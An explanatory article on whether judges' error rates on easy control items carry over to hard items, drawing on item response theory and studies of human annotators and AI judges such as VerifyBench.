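# Whether judges' error rates on easy items carry over to hard items

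## Control items and what their error rate is used for

To evaluate an AI system, developers and researchers usually need a *judge*, a person or an AI model that gives a verdict on each output, such as accept or reject. Judges make mistakes, so evaluators often mix in *control items*, which have a known and obvious right verdict. A judge's *control error rate* is the share of control items on which the judge gives the wrong verdict. Evaluators readily treat this as the judge's error rate on the whole job, although the control items may be much easier than the rest.

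Suppose an AI agent does office tasks for a company, and two reviewers independently decide whether each piece of work meets the request. The company mixes in controls, such as an empty file submitted as a finished report. Each reviewer gets about 3% of the controls wrong. On the hard cases, which the company most wants settled, the reviewers disagree 39% of the time.

The 3% error rate on controls isn't enough to tell whether mistakes explain most of the reviewers' 39% disagreement rate on hard cases. Two reviewers who err independently on 3% of items would disagree on only about 6% of them. If the control error rate also holds for hard cases, mistakes explain little of the disagreement, and the most obvious other cause is the wording of the requests. But if the reviewers err far more often on hard cases, mistakes could produce most of the disagreement, and rewriting the requests would help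 little.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had AI models judge whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions were correct, given the verified answers. They built 60 judges from ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, and sorted the items by how much the judges agreed. On the 124 items where at least 90% but not all of the judges agreed, two judges that differed only in the underlying model gave different verdicts 6.2% of the time. On the 47 items with less agreement, they did so 36.5% of the time. The researchers call these 47 items "ambiguous", but they also decided by hand whether each answer was correct. If those decisions are right and no other verdict was defensible, the disagreement came from error. Because the judges' own agreement defined the two groups, some gap between them was bound to appear, so the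 figures don't measure how fast error grows with difficulty.

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A judge can err by accepting a bad output (a *false acceptance*) or by rejecting a good one (a *false rejection*). A single control error rate combines the two, so it can be low even for a judge who doesn't distinguish good outputs from bad. For example, a reviewer who accepts everything without reading it has a control error rate of 3% on a set of 97 good outputs and 3 bad ones.

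The direction of error also matters when two judges are compared. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors on the 124 near-agreement items were all false acceptances, while GPT-5.5's were all false rejections. Accuracy on these items differed between models by only 2.8 percentage points on average. A lenient judge and a strict one can therefore have similar error rates on fairly easy items and still disagree on a large share of the harder ones, because the lenient judge accepts items it cannot decide and the strict judge rejects them.

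### Hard items and ambiguous items

*Difficulty* is how likely judges of a given ability are to err on an item that has one right verdict. An item is *ambiguous* if the instructions allow more than one defensible verdict, so two faultless judges can disagree.

An item can be hard without being ambiguous. Suppose an agent is proving a theorem, and on the third page it divides by a quantity that is zero in one case the theorem covers. The proof as written is invalid. Anyone who notices the error will reject the proof, but many competent reviewers will miss it. If two reviewers disagree about the proof, one of them has made a mistake, so the disagreement doesn't show that the instructions need improving.

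Suppose an agent is asked to "make it short" and cuts a 900-word memo to 300 words. Two reviewers need no skill to count the words and see that nothing important is missing. But the request doesn't specify a length, so there is no single right verdict on whether 300 words is short. If one reviewer accepts the memo and the other rejects it, neither has made an error. More expertise or care would not resolve their disagreement, but a word limit in the request would.

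Reading-comprehension data suggest that questions can be hard without being ambiguous. *QuALITY* (2021), a set of questions about long passages, has a hard subset made up of the questions that most annotators answered wrongly under time pressure. New annotators then answered a sample of the questions in groups of three. Their majority vote was wrong on 3.0% of the easy questions and 10.9% of the hard ones. They marked 98.5% of the questions as answerable and unambiguous. Even if all the remaining questions were in the hard half, they would make up only about 3% of it, too few to account for the errors there. However, the dataset already excluded questions that most annotators found ambiguous, and annotators would not report an ambiguity they failed to notice. They were also answering questions themselves, which is a different task from judging an AI's answers.

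Difficulty depends on who is judging. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight people and 17 AI models who scored the same 1,600 news summaries on several qualities. After adjusting for each summary's quality and each rater's strictness, the researchers measured how far the ratings deviated from their statistical model's predictions. They counted a rating task as hard for a group if the deviation was above that group's median. By this measure, scoring consistency was hard 74.7% of the time for the AI models and 50.8% for people, while scoring coherence was hard 34.8% of the time for the AI models and 57.3% for people. The measure also picks up disagreement between raters, so it does not isolate difficulty. Still, the result suggests that control items that look obvious to people may be hard for an AI judge.

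Researchers do not always distinguish difficulty from ambiguity. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a label into three parts, which come from the item, the annotator's lasting habits, and passing conditions such as fatigue. The item part includes both difficulty and ambiguity. This is reasonable for finding troublesome items, but the company cannot use it to decide whether to rewrite its requests or hire better reviewers. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) likewise groups inattention, mistakes and unclear guidelines as "noise", separate from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience.

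*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) separates error from ambiguity because the two need different fixes. It lists three other sources of trouble: items that nobody could label, subjective questions, and the annotator's identity. It also points out that annotators may all read an ambiguous instruction the same way. An item can therefore be ambiguous even when judges agree on it, and judges who disagree may also be making errors.

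### Gold questions, and why they tend to be easy

Control items were in use before AI judges. Companies that pay large numbers of people online to label data call them gold questions or test questions, and *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes them as the most commonly used quality assurance technique in such work. Appen, which runs a platform for paid annotation, inserts rows with known answers at random throughout a job. A worker may first have to pass a quiz made up only of these rows, and then sees more of them while working. If the worker's accuracy on them drops below a threshold the customer sets, the platform removes the worker. Workers who miss a question see a written reason for the right answer, so the questions also serve as training. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 test questions per job,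 because no worker can see the same one twice. It also recommends an even split between "yes" and "no" answers, which guards against a reviewer who accepts everything.

A gold question needs an answer that nobody can reasonably contest. If the official answer is debatable, the customer can't tell whether a miss is the worker's fault or the question's. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked maintainers of open-source software to review code changes without telling them who had written each one. As known good work, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR attributes this partly to subjectivity in the last stage of approval, since the maintainers rated about 85% of these changes as at least four-fifths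 of the way to acceptable. Some of the rejections may be mistakes, and others may be defensible judgments about style.

People who make gold questions look for items with indisputable answers, and the usual ways of finding them remove hard items along with ambiguous ones. Appen tells customers that they can skip rows that would make poor test questions "due to subjectivity or difficulty", and suggests using rows with high confidence when a customer struggles to balance the answers. If too many workers miss and contest the test questions, the platform pauses the job so that the customer can review and edit them. A flawed question will trigger the pause, but a sound question that is too hard for most workers may also trigger it, and the customer can't tell the two apart from the error counts.

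Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, selected golden questions automatically. They used a reward model, an AI model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer, and picked the pairs on which its prediction was most certain. In each of the two pairs they finally used, one response had a predicted probability above 99.99% of being preferred. Such pairs are very likely unambiguous, and most people will find them easy.

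Guides to gold questions recommend making them resemble the ordinary items. Checco and colleagues list similarity in meaning and structure among the requirements, and Appen wants test questions that workers cannot tell from the rest. This is meant to stop workers from spotting the checks and saving their effort for them. But items that look alike are not always equally hard to judge, since an empty report can have the same layout as a subtly wrong one. Liu and colleagues go further and say golden questions should follow the same distribution as the other items, but choosing the most certain ones takes them all from one end of that distribution. A control can in principle have a clear-cut answer and still be hard. Someone who plants a subtle flaw in a proof knows the right verdict even if few reviewers find the flaw, though making such controls takes more work than picking out obvious cases.

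### Three versions of the question

Whether control errors carry over to hard items is a different question depending on what has to carry over.

*Transfer of level* means that a judge's error rate is the same on hard items as on easy ones. A reviewer who errs on 3% of the controls would then err on 3% of the hard cases. Some common statistical models of annotators assume something close to this. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) explains that in a widely used model by Dawid and Skene, the correct label is the only property of an item that affects an annotator's response. A judge would then accept subtly bad outputs as often as glaringly bad ones. The pooled error rate can still be higher on the hard cases if the judge is more prone to false acceptances than to false rejections and a larger share of the hard cases are bad outputs.

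*Transfer of ranking* is a much weaker condition. It requires only that judges who err less on easy items also err less on hard ones. If one reviewer errs on 2% of controls and 20% of hard cases, and another on 5% and 35%, the ranking carries over, but the control error rates understate the level on hard cases by a factor of seven or more.

The remaining version is *prediction from a fitted model of difficulty*. Here nobody expects the two error rates to match, and a formula connects them. In the Rasch model, which Cong and colleagues take as their starting point, a judge has an ability θ, an item has a difficulty *b*, and the probability of a right response is

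1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

By this formula, a judge who errs on 3% of the controls would err on about 19% of items two units harder and 38% of items three units harder. Other models add terms for slips and guesses. The evaluator needs data beyond the control error rate to estimate how much harder the hard items are, and the accuracy of the prediction depends on both that estimate and the formula.

A platform can use easy questions to screen out its worst workers if the people who fail them also do worse on the real work, which is transfer of ranking. Liu and colleagues tested this with 45 paid annotators, who each chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Those who got both golden questions right chose correctly on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the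 experiment supports transfer of ranking from very easy items to easy ones but doesn't show whether it extends to hard ones. A customer who takes an 80% pass mark on test questions to mean 80% accuracy on everything else is relying on transfer of level, meaning that the error rate itself carries over.

Correcting scores requires either that judges have the same error rate on hard items as on the control items, or a model that estimates their error rate on hard items. METR divided the AI agents' acceptance rates by 68%, the rate at which maintainers accepted known good human changes, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. This is sound only if maintainers reject good work by AI agents as often as they rejected the good human work. The company with the two reviewers needs a similar assumption if it subtracts the disagreement that a 3% error rate would produce and attributes the rest of the 39% disagreement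 to badly worded requests. It would be assuming that its reviewers err on 3% of the hard cases, which it has not measured.

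## Slips, guesses and errors of ability

A control error rate combines errors with different causes. A reviewer who knows that an empty file isn't a finished report might still click "accept" by accident, which is a *slip*. Another reviewer who can't follow a long financial model might accept it on a hunch, which is a *guess*. If the hunch is wrong, it is also an *ability error*, because the item was too hard for the reviewer. Harder items produce more ability errors but not necessarily more slips, so what a 3% control error rate implies for hard cases depends on which kinds of error make up the 3%.

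Item response theory, a family of statistical models for test results, is one way to separate slips, guesses and errors of ability. Each model gives the probability that a particular person answers a particular item correctly, which for a judge means giving the right verdict.

### From the Rasch model to four parameters

In the Rasch model, the simplest of the family, a judge whose ability θ equals the item's difficulty *b* is right half the time. The judge is right 73% of the time if θ is one unit above *b*, and 95% of the time if it is three units above. Adding three more parameters relaxes the assumptions behind this curve.

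An item's *discrimination*, *a*, is how sharply it separates judges whose ability is just above its difficulty from those just below. The Rasch model sets *a* to 1 for every item. A judge one unit above the difficulty is right 82% of the time if *a* is 1.5, but only 62% if *a* is 0.5. An output whose verdict depends on one error in a formula may discriminate well, since judges who understand the formula will usually see the error and others won't.

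The *lower asymptote*, *c*, is the probability that a judge whose ability is far too low for the item still gives the right verdict. In the Rasch model this probability falls towards zero as items get harder. But a judge who guesses at random between accept and reject is right half the time, so 0.5 is the natural value for a two-way verdict. If the judge leans one way, 0.5 holds only as an average over good and bad outputs. For example, if she accepts every output she can't decide on, her *c* is 1 for good outputs and 0 for bad ones.

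The *upper asymptote*, *d*, is the probability that a judge with far more ability than the item needs gives the right verdict. The slip rate is 1 − *d*. The Rasch model sets *d* to 1, meaning that such a judge never errs. In practice, people misread, get distracted and press the wrong key. An AI judge that samples its answers at random can also slip, getting an item wrong in one run and right in most others.

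With all four parameters, the formula is

P(correct) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^−*a*(θ − *b*)).

Setting *a* = 1, *c* = 0 and *d* = 1 turns it back into the Rasch model.

Meng, Xu and colleagues, in *Marginalized Maximum a Posteriori Estimation for the 4-Parameter Logistic Model*, describe the same formula as a process with two steps. The judge is either capable of deciding the item or not, and the probability of being capable is

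*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*(θ − *b*)).

A capable judge gives the right verdict with probability *d*, and a judge who isn't capable gives it with probability *c*. The error rate is then a sum of two parts:

error = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*).

The left-hand part consists of slips and the right-hand part of wrong guesses, which count as ability errors in the model. The data show only whether each verdict was right or wrong, not whether the judge was capable on that item, so the split into slips and guesses is inferred from the shape of the fitted curve.

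### Two judges who look alike on easy items

Suppose every item has *c* = 0.5, *d* = 0.97 and *a* = 1.5. A stronger judge has ability 1 and a weaker judge has ability 0. The controls have difficulty −3 and the hard items have difficulty 1.

On a control, the stronger judge's *a*(θ − *b*) is 1.5 × 4 = 6, so *p* is 0.9975. The probability of a right verdict is then 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.9975 = 0.9688, which gives an error rate of 3.1%. For the weaker judge, *a*(θ − *b*) is 4.5, *p* is 0.989 and the error rate is 3.5%. On a hard item, the stronger judge's ability equals the difficulty, so *p* is 0.5 and the error rate is 26.5%. The weaker judge's *p* is 0.182 on that item, and the error rate is 41.4%.

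| Judge | Item | Capable of deciding it | Slips | Wrong guesses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Control | 99.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| Weaker | Control | 98.9% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Stronger | Hard | 50.0% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 26.5% |
| Weaker | Hard | 18.2% | 0.5% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

Slips make up 96% of the stronger judge's errors on the controls but only 6% on the hard items. Slips also happen less often on hard items, because a judge can slip only on an item she was able to decide.

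The two judges differ by 15 percentage points on the hard items and by 0.4 points on the controls. To find out how many controls an evaluator would need to tell them apart, take the usual formula for comparing two error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂. For a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each judge needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) + *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)] / (*e*₁ − *e*₂)²

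items. With the unrounded error rates on the controls, this gives roughly 31,000 controls for each judge. With the error rates on the hard items, it gives about 150 items.

Even when each judge answers 100 controls, the upper end of Appen's recommended range, the weaker judge makes more errors than the stronger one only about 48% of the time. The weaker judge makes fewer errors about 36% of the time, and they tie otherwise.

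Greater ability barely changes a judge's error rate on the controls. A judge of ability 3 errs on 3.0% of the controls and 5.2% of the hard items. Among judges whose error rates on hard items range from 5% to 41%, error rates on the controls differ by at most about half a percentage point. Easy items therefore measure the slip rate and provide almost no information about ability.

Fairly easy controls can be informative, as long as they are hard enough for some judges to fail. If the controls had difficulty −1 instead of −3, the stronger judge would err on 5.2% of them and the weaker judge on 11.6%. About 300 controls per judge would then be enough to tell the two apart.

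A model without slips leads to the opposite mistake, predicting far too much error on the hard items. The Rasch model treats the stronger judge's 3.1% error rate on the controls entirely as a lack of ability, so for items four units harder it predicts an error rate of 64%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Assuming that the error rate stays at 3.1% gives a prediction that is far too low. The control error rate alone can't show which prediction is closer to the truth.

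### Why the slip parameter fell out of use and came back

Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, introduced a fourth parameter, *d*, into a model that already had parameters for discrimination, difficulty and guessing. They compared the two models on four data sets. Adding *d* raised the likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the data, in only two of them, and the students' ability estimates generally stayed the same.

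Barton and Lord used fixed values of *d* instead of estimating it from the data. According to Meng and colleagues, they tried some values slightly below 1 and applied the same value to every item in a test. If most items have a slip rate near zero, a fixed value can fit worse than assuming no slips, so the result doesn't rule out that able students slipped often on particular items.

Evaluators who use controls still cannot ignore slips, even though the ability estimates were unchanged. On a test that covers a range of difficulties, the harder questions separate strong students from weak ones, whatever happens on the easy questions. If all the controls are easy, an evaluator who mistakes slips for a lack of ability has no harder questions with which to correct the mistake.

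One reason researchers returned to the model was adaptive testing, in which a computer picks each question according to the student's answers so far. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, showed that early mistakes by able students can cause the test to underestimate their ability considerably, even when it has 45 questions. Similarly, a platform that judges reviewers by a handful of controls at the start of a job may remove an able reviewer after one or two slips.

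Another reason came from questionnaires about mental health and behaviour, where people with a strong trait may be reluctant to admit it. Waller and Feuerstahler, in *Bayesian Modal Estimation of the Four-Parameter Item Response Model*, found that the four-parameter model fitted three scales of a personality questionnaire for adolescents better than simpler models did. Culpepper (2015), in *Revisiting the 4-Parameter Item Response Model*, applied a closely related model to 7,491 adolescents' answers about bullying and concluded that estimating both asymptotes was worthwhile in large surveys. In such data, 1 − *d* may measure reluctance to admit a trait rather than carelessness.

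How much the fourth parameter helps depends on what the researcher wants to know. In *Estimation of a four-parameter item response theory model*, Loken and Rulison (2010) generated data with slips and fitted models with and without this parameter, the upper asymptote. The ability estimates correlated almost perfectly across models, but at the high and low ends of the scale, leaving it out gave confidence intervals that contained the true ability less often than they should.

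Meng and colleagues found similar results in real data from a state reading test with 50 questions and 2,000 students. Ability estimates with and without slips correlated at 0.98, but the model without slips gave slightly lower estimates for the ablest students. The four-parameter model, which allows for slips, fitted better overall. It also fitted better than versions that gave every question the same upper asymptote of 0.98, 0.95 or 0.90, which suggests that able students missed some questions much more often than other questions. On one question, the probability of a right answer levelled off at about 0.85, even for the ablest students.

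### Why slip rates are hard to estimate

Linacre, in *Item Discrimination, Guessing and Carelessness Asymptotes* (2004), calls the guessing and carelessness asymptotes "notoriously difficult to estimate" and suggests that this is why Lord abandoned the four-parameter model. Estimating the carelessness asymptote, *d*, requires people whose ability is far above the item's difficulty, since only their errors are mostly slips, and few people are that far above a hard item.

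In Meng and colleagues' simulation with 1,000 test-takers, the typical error in the estimate of *d* was 0.03 for a fairly easy item (*a* = 0.92, *b* = −0.48). For a harder item (*a* = 0.49, *b* = 1.60), it was 0.14, which is larger than that item's true slip rate of 0.10. As a rough guide, Meng and colleagues treat a person as informative about *d* when *a*(θ − *b*) is above 2, which corresponds to an 88% chance of being capable. About one person in 20 in the simulated population met this threshold for the easier item, and practically nobody met it for the harder one.

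By the same guide, in a population with average ability 0 and standard deviation 1, about 95% of judges would give answers that are informative about slips on the controls in the two-judge example. Easy controls are therefore useful for estimating slip rates, but slips are rare, so small samples give only rough estimates. If a reviewer gets 3 of 100 controls wrong, a 95% confidence interval for the control error rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

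An evaluator could instead try to estimate slips on the hard items directly, but that requires judges who find those items easy. A company with enough such judges would probably let them decide the hard cases.

### Whether a slip rate belongs to the judge

In the four-parameter model as researchers now use it, each item has its own upper asymptote, *d*, which is the same for all judges, although people commonly speak of the slip rate as a trait of the judge. Two judges of equal ability therefore have the same chance of slipping on a given item, even if one of them is habitually careless. Under this model, a slip rate of 3% on an empty file implies nothing about the slip rate on a 40-page report.

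Slip rates could well vary with the number of figures a judge has to check. Suppose a reviewer misreads one figure in 200, and any misreading leads to a wrong verdict. She would err on 0.5% of items with one figure to check and on 18% of items with forty. The longer items require no extra knowledge, but they give her more chances to slip.

The DINA model ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate") also gives each item its own slip rate. *Cognitive Assessment Models with Few Assumptions, and Connections with Nonparametric IRT* (Junker and Sijtsma, 2000) examines the model in detail. It replaces the ability scale with a list of skills that a person either has or lacks, and each item requires some of these skills. A person who has all the skills an item requires answers correctly with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the item's slip parameter. A person who lacks one or more of them answers correctly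 with probability *g*, the item's guess parameter.

The model shows why controls can miss a judge's lack of skill. Suppose the hard cases require knowledge of tax law and the controls require only the ability to open a file. Every reviewer can open a file, so all their errors on controls are slips. A reviewer who doesn't know tax law will do as well on the controls as one who does, but will guess on the hard cases. Junker and Sijtsma note that estimates of *s* depend only on answers from people the model treats as having all the required skills, while estimates of *g* depend only on answers from people it treats as lacking at least one. Collecting more controls of the same kind therefore improves the estimate of slips on those controls, but doesn't help estimate skill, slips or guessing on the hard cases.

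The names of the slip and guessing parameters, *s* and *g*, can mislead. Junker and Sijtsma describe them as simply false negative and false positive rates, and warn that actual slipping and guessing "may be the least important reason" for such results. A capable person may fail because the task is poorly worded, because they used a different method from the one the researcher had in mind, or because the researcher left a necessary skill off the list. The company with the two reviewers wants to separate mistakes from badly worded requests, but a fitted slip parameter can include both.

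Their example also shows that data may provide little information about slips. They fitted the DINA model to the results of 417 schoolchildren on nine reasoning tasks. The tentative estimates of *s* were all between 0.46 and 0.49, with standard deviations of almost 0.3. These values are close to what they had assumed before using any data, so the children's answers had barely changed them.

AI judges present the same problem of interpretation. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted the four-parameter model to the answers of 114 AI models on seven benchmarks, four of which test how well a model picks the best of several responses. About 64% of the 19,164 fitted items had an upper asymptote above 0.999, so the fitted model attributed practically no slips to the strongest systems on most items. Slips were rarely the reason for a low upper asymptote.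 Among the 200 items with the lowest values, excluding those classed as subjective, 87% had a wrong reference answer. This percentage is approximate because an AI model classified the items from other models' judgments. Land and Bikel add that a low upper asymptote can also mean that an item is ambiguous or too difficult for even the best models.

A control that strong judges keep failing may have the wrong official verdict. Counting those failures as slips would inflate every judge's control error rate, and the best judges' rates would rise the most because they would agree with the wrong verdict least often.

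### Slips that depend on context, and lapses that don't

A slip rate can also vary from one answer to the next. Research on computer tutors often uses Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which updates the probability that a student knows a skill after each answer. The standard version fixes the probabilities of slipping and guessing for each skill. Baker, Corbett and Aleven (2008), in *More Accurate Student Modeling through Contextual Estimation of Slip and Guess Probabilities*, let these probabilities depend on the context of each answer. This improved predictions of whether students would answer correctly later in the tutor, but the same method was worse at predicting scores on a test taken afterwards.

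San Pedro, Baker and Rodrigo (2011), in *Detecting Carelessness through Contextual Estimation of Slip Probabilities among Students*, used the idea to build a detector of carelessness from the logs of a tutor that teaches scatterplots. They define a careless error the same way as a slip, as a wrong answer from a student who knows the right one. Evaluators who log how reviewers work could try something similar. But if a reviewer's slips depend on context, the average rate on controls applies to the hard cases only when the contexts are alike. A reviewer who takes two seconds to judge an empty file may work quite differently on a long report.

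The model closest to the everyday idea of a careless person comes from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. In a typical experiment an observer tries to detect a faint pattern, and the experimenter varies its contrast. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The Psychometric Function*, write the probability of a correct response as

ψ(*x*) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)*F*(*x*),

where *x* is the strength of the stimulus and *F* rises from 0 to 1 as the stimulus gets stronger. This has the same form as the four-parameter model, with γ in place of *c* and 1 − λ in place of *d*. The *lapse rate* λ is the rate at which the observer responds wrongly no matter how strong the stimulus is. It belongs to the observer on a particular task, and it stays the same for faint and strong stimuli.

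Wichmann and Hill describe a lapse as a mishap, such as a blink, that replaces the observer's normal response. If the observer then guesses between two options, half of the mishaps still produce a right answer. By this reasoning, a reviewer with a 3% lapse rate may be guessing on 6% of items. If a mishap always counts as an error, for example because the observer responded too late, a 3% lapse rate means mishaps affect only 3% of items.

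A single lapse can distort the fitted curve if the model doesn't allow for lapses. In a hypothetical example, Wichmann and Hill take an observer who makes no errors in 49 trials with the strongest stimulus, then blinks on the 50th and guesses wrongly. If the researcher has fixed the lapse rate, λ, at zero, that error cuts the curve's estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560, but if λ is estimated too, the slope is almost unchanged at 1.062. An evaluator who fits a curve to verdicts on easy and hard items without allowing for slips could likewise greatly underestimate how fast errors increase with difficulty.

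Their remedy is to estimate the lapse rate λ but restrict it to between 0 and 6%. A higher rate, they say, usually means that something went wrong with the experiment, and an observer who really lapses that often needs to be encouraged or replaced. They also warn that the fitted λ can be misleadingly large when the experiment has no trials on which the observer performs near the maximum, the equivalent of easy control items for a judge.

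The assumption that λ is constant has limits even in psychophysics. Wichmann and Hill assume in their simulations that the chance of a mishap stays the same within a block of trials, and a judge who gets tired may start to lapse more often or lose ability. The models also differ in what they hold constant:

| Model | The slip rate can differ between | The slip rate is the same for |
|---|---|---|
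| Rasch | Nothing, since it is always zero | All judges and items |
| Barton and Lord's version of the four-parameter model | Tests | All judges and items in a test |
| Four-parameter model with a separate *d* for each item | Items | All judges |
| DINA | Items | All judges who have the required skills |
| Psychophysical lapse rate | Observers and tasks | Stimuli of every strength |
| Contextual slip | Individual answers | Answers given in the same context |

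Of these, only the lapse-rate model lets an evaluator measure how often a particular reviewer slips on easy items and expect the same slip rate on hard ones. Even under that model, the reviewer's total error rate is higher on hard items, because they add errors of ability.

If slip rates are a trait of each judge, they can also make the controls rank judges in the wrong order. Suppose the stronger judge in the example is careless and slips on 6% of the items she could decide, while the weaker judge still slips on 3%. The stronger judge then errs on 6.1% of the controls and the weaker judge on 3.5%, but on the hard items the stronger judge errs on 28.0% and the weaker judge on 41.4%. A company that kept only the reviewer with fewer errors on the controls would lose the one who is better on the hard items.

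## How judges' errors change with difficulty

The error rates of the two judges in the example above came from a formula. To measure how real judges' error rates change with difficulty, researchers have to give the same judges an easier and a harder set of items and know the right verdict on every item. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides two such sets for AI judges.

### The same judges on an easier and a harder set

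Each VerifyBench item has a question, a reference answer and an AI model's response. The judge decides whether the response agrees with the reference answer, which can be difficult when the response puts the right answer in an unusual form. The standard set has 2,000 responses, half right and half wrong. To make the hard set, VerifyBench-Hard, the researchers had five strong AI models judge a large pool of responses and sampled from those on which the models split three to two. At least two people labelled each response in both sets, and another person settled any disagreements. After the researchers removed unsuitable items, the hard set had 1,000 responses.

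In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026) gave seven AI judges 150 standard items and 100 hard ones. The judges were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge gave ten verdicts on every item under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500. One prompt was Yan and colleagues' own, another added a request to rate the item's difficulty, and the third withheld the reference answer.

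Yan and colleagues report accuracy on both full sets for five of the seven judges. The table gives these figures as error rates. It also shows the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates that Zhang and Martinez measured on their standard sample with the same prompt.

| Judge | Standard set, sample of 150 | Standard set, all 2,000 | Hard set, all 1,000 | Hard rate divided by standard rate (full sets) |
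|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5% | 5.2% | 15.7% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% | 4.2% | 28.2% | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 6.0% | 29.1% | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.0% | 18.9% | 48.5% | 2.6 |
| gemma-3-1b-it | 45.4% | 47.4% | 66.3% | 1.4 |

The other two judges, Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, are newer than the benchmark. Their average error rates on the standard sample were 5.5% and 4.7%.

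For all five judges, the error rate on the standard set is a poor estimate of the error rate on the hard set. Qwen3-32B, for example, makes about 42 errors per 1,000 verdicts on the standard set and 282 on the hard set.

The judges rank in the same order on the full standard and hard sets, except that gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B swap places. Qwen3-32B has a slightly lower error rate on the standard set, but nearly twice the error rate of gpt-oss-20b on the hard one. In Zhang and Martinez's sample, gpt-oss-20b had a slightly lower error rate on the standard items too, so those items barely distinguish the two judges.

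The increase also varies too much between judges for a simple formula to predict it. When judges move to the hard set, their log-odds of a right verdict (the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) fall by 1.2 for gpt-oss-20b and by 2.2 for Qwen3-32B. The Rasch model predicts the same fall for every judge if all items within a set are equally difficult. Applying gpt-oss-20b's fall to Qwen3-32B would predict an error rate of 13% on the hard set, less than half the actual rate. Applying Qwen3-32B's fall to gpt-oss-20b would predict 33%, more than twice the actual rate.

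### Other differences between the two sets

The two sets differ in their share of wrong responses as well as in difficulty. Half of the standard responses are wrong, compared with 70.9% of the hard ones. This alone raises the error rate of a judge that tends to accept too many responses, as many AI judges do. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI judges, found that false acceptances made up 60–65% of the errors of its three best judges.

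If a judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates both stayed constant, the change in the mix of right and wrong responses could raise its overall error rate by at most 42%, and only if the judge never rejected a right response. The error rate of gemma-3-1b-it rose by about that much, but the other judges' error rates rose far too much for the change in mix to explain. On Zhang and Martinez's samples, gemma-3-1b-it's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 on the standard items and 1.07 on the hard ones. A judge that accepts right and wrong responses equally often would have a sum of 1, so gemma-3-1b-it had little ability to tell them apart even on the standard items.

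The mix also makes the error rates on the hard set difficult to interpret. A judge that rejected every response would err on 29.1% of the hard set, the same rate as Qwen3-8B. With the reference answer, all seven of Zhang and Martinez's judges had a sensitivity and specificity that added up to more than 1 on the hard sample, so none was merely rejecting at random, but this can't be seen from the overall error rate alone.

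Yan and colleagues also tested math-verify, a program that compares answers by fixed rules, and it made fewer errors on the hard set (24.0%) than on the standard set (33.1%). According to Zhang and Martinez, it fails mainly on correct answers written in a different form from the reference, and the hard set has fewer correct answers to reject. An evaluator who assumed that the error rate on the standard set carried over would overestimate the program's errors on the hard set.

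The two sets also differ in their mix of answer types. Multiple-choice answers make up 25% of the standard set and 43% of the hard set, while algebraic expressions fall from 25% to 9%. This doesn't explain why the judges err more on the hard set, because the best judges make the fewest errors on multiple choice in the standard set. Qwen3-32B errs on only 1.0% of the standard multiple-choice items, compared with 6.0% of the expressions. On the hard set, multiple choice becomes its worst type, with errors on 31.9% of the items, compared with 18.2% of the expressions. gpt-oss-20b, however, makes the fewest errors on multiple choice in both sets.

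Part of the increase comes from how the hard items were selected. When five models split three to two on whether a response is right, two or three of them must be wrong, so their average error rate on the selected items had to be between 40% and 60%, even if other judges would find the items easy. Yan and colleagues tested these five models on the finished sets and found an average error rate of 8.9% on the standard set and 39.4% on the hard one. The second figure is slightly below 40%, presumably because models can change their verdicts between runs.

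Qwen3-32B was one of the five models and gpt-oss-20b was not, so some of the difference between them comes from how the hard items were selected. However, error rates also rose for strong judges that took no part in the selection. DeepSeek-R1's went from 4.9% to 13.4%, gpt-oss-120b's from 4.2% to 12.1%, and GPT-4o's from 6.9% to 27.4%. These judges may share some weaknesses with the five models, in which case their error rates would have risen less on hard items chosen without AI. The figures show that error rates can change several-fold with difficulty, but they don't give a multiplier for other tasks.

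### Worse than chance without the reference answer

In many evaluations no reference answer exists, so the judge has to work out the right answer itself. Zhang and Martinez's third prompt imitates this situation. With this prompt, all seven judges accepted a larger share of the wrong responses than of the right ones on the hard sample, by between 10 and 32 percentage points. Each judge's sensitivity and specificity therefore added up to less than 1, with totals from 0.68 to 0.90.

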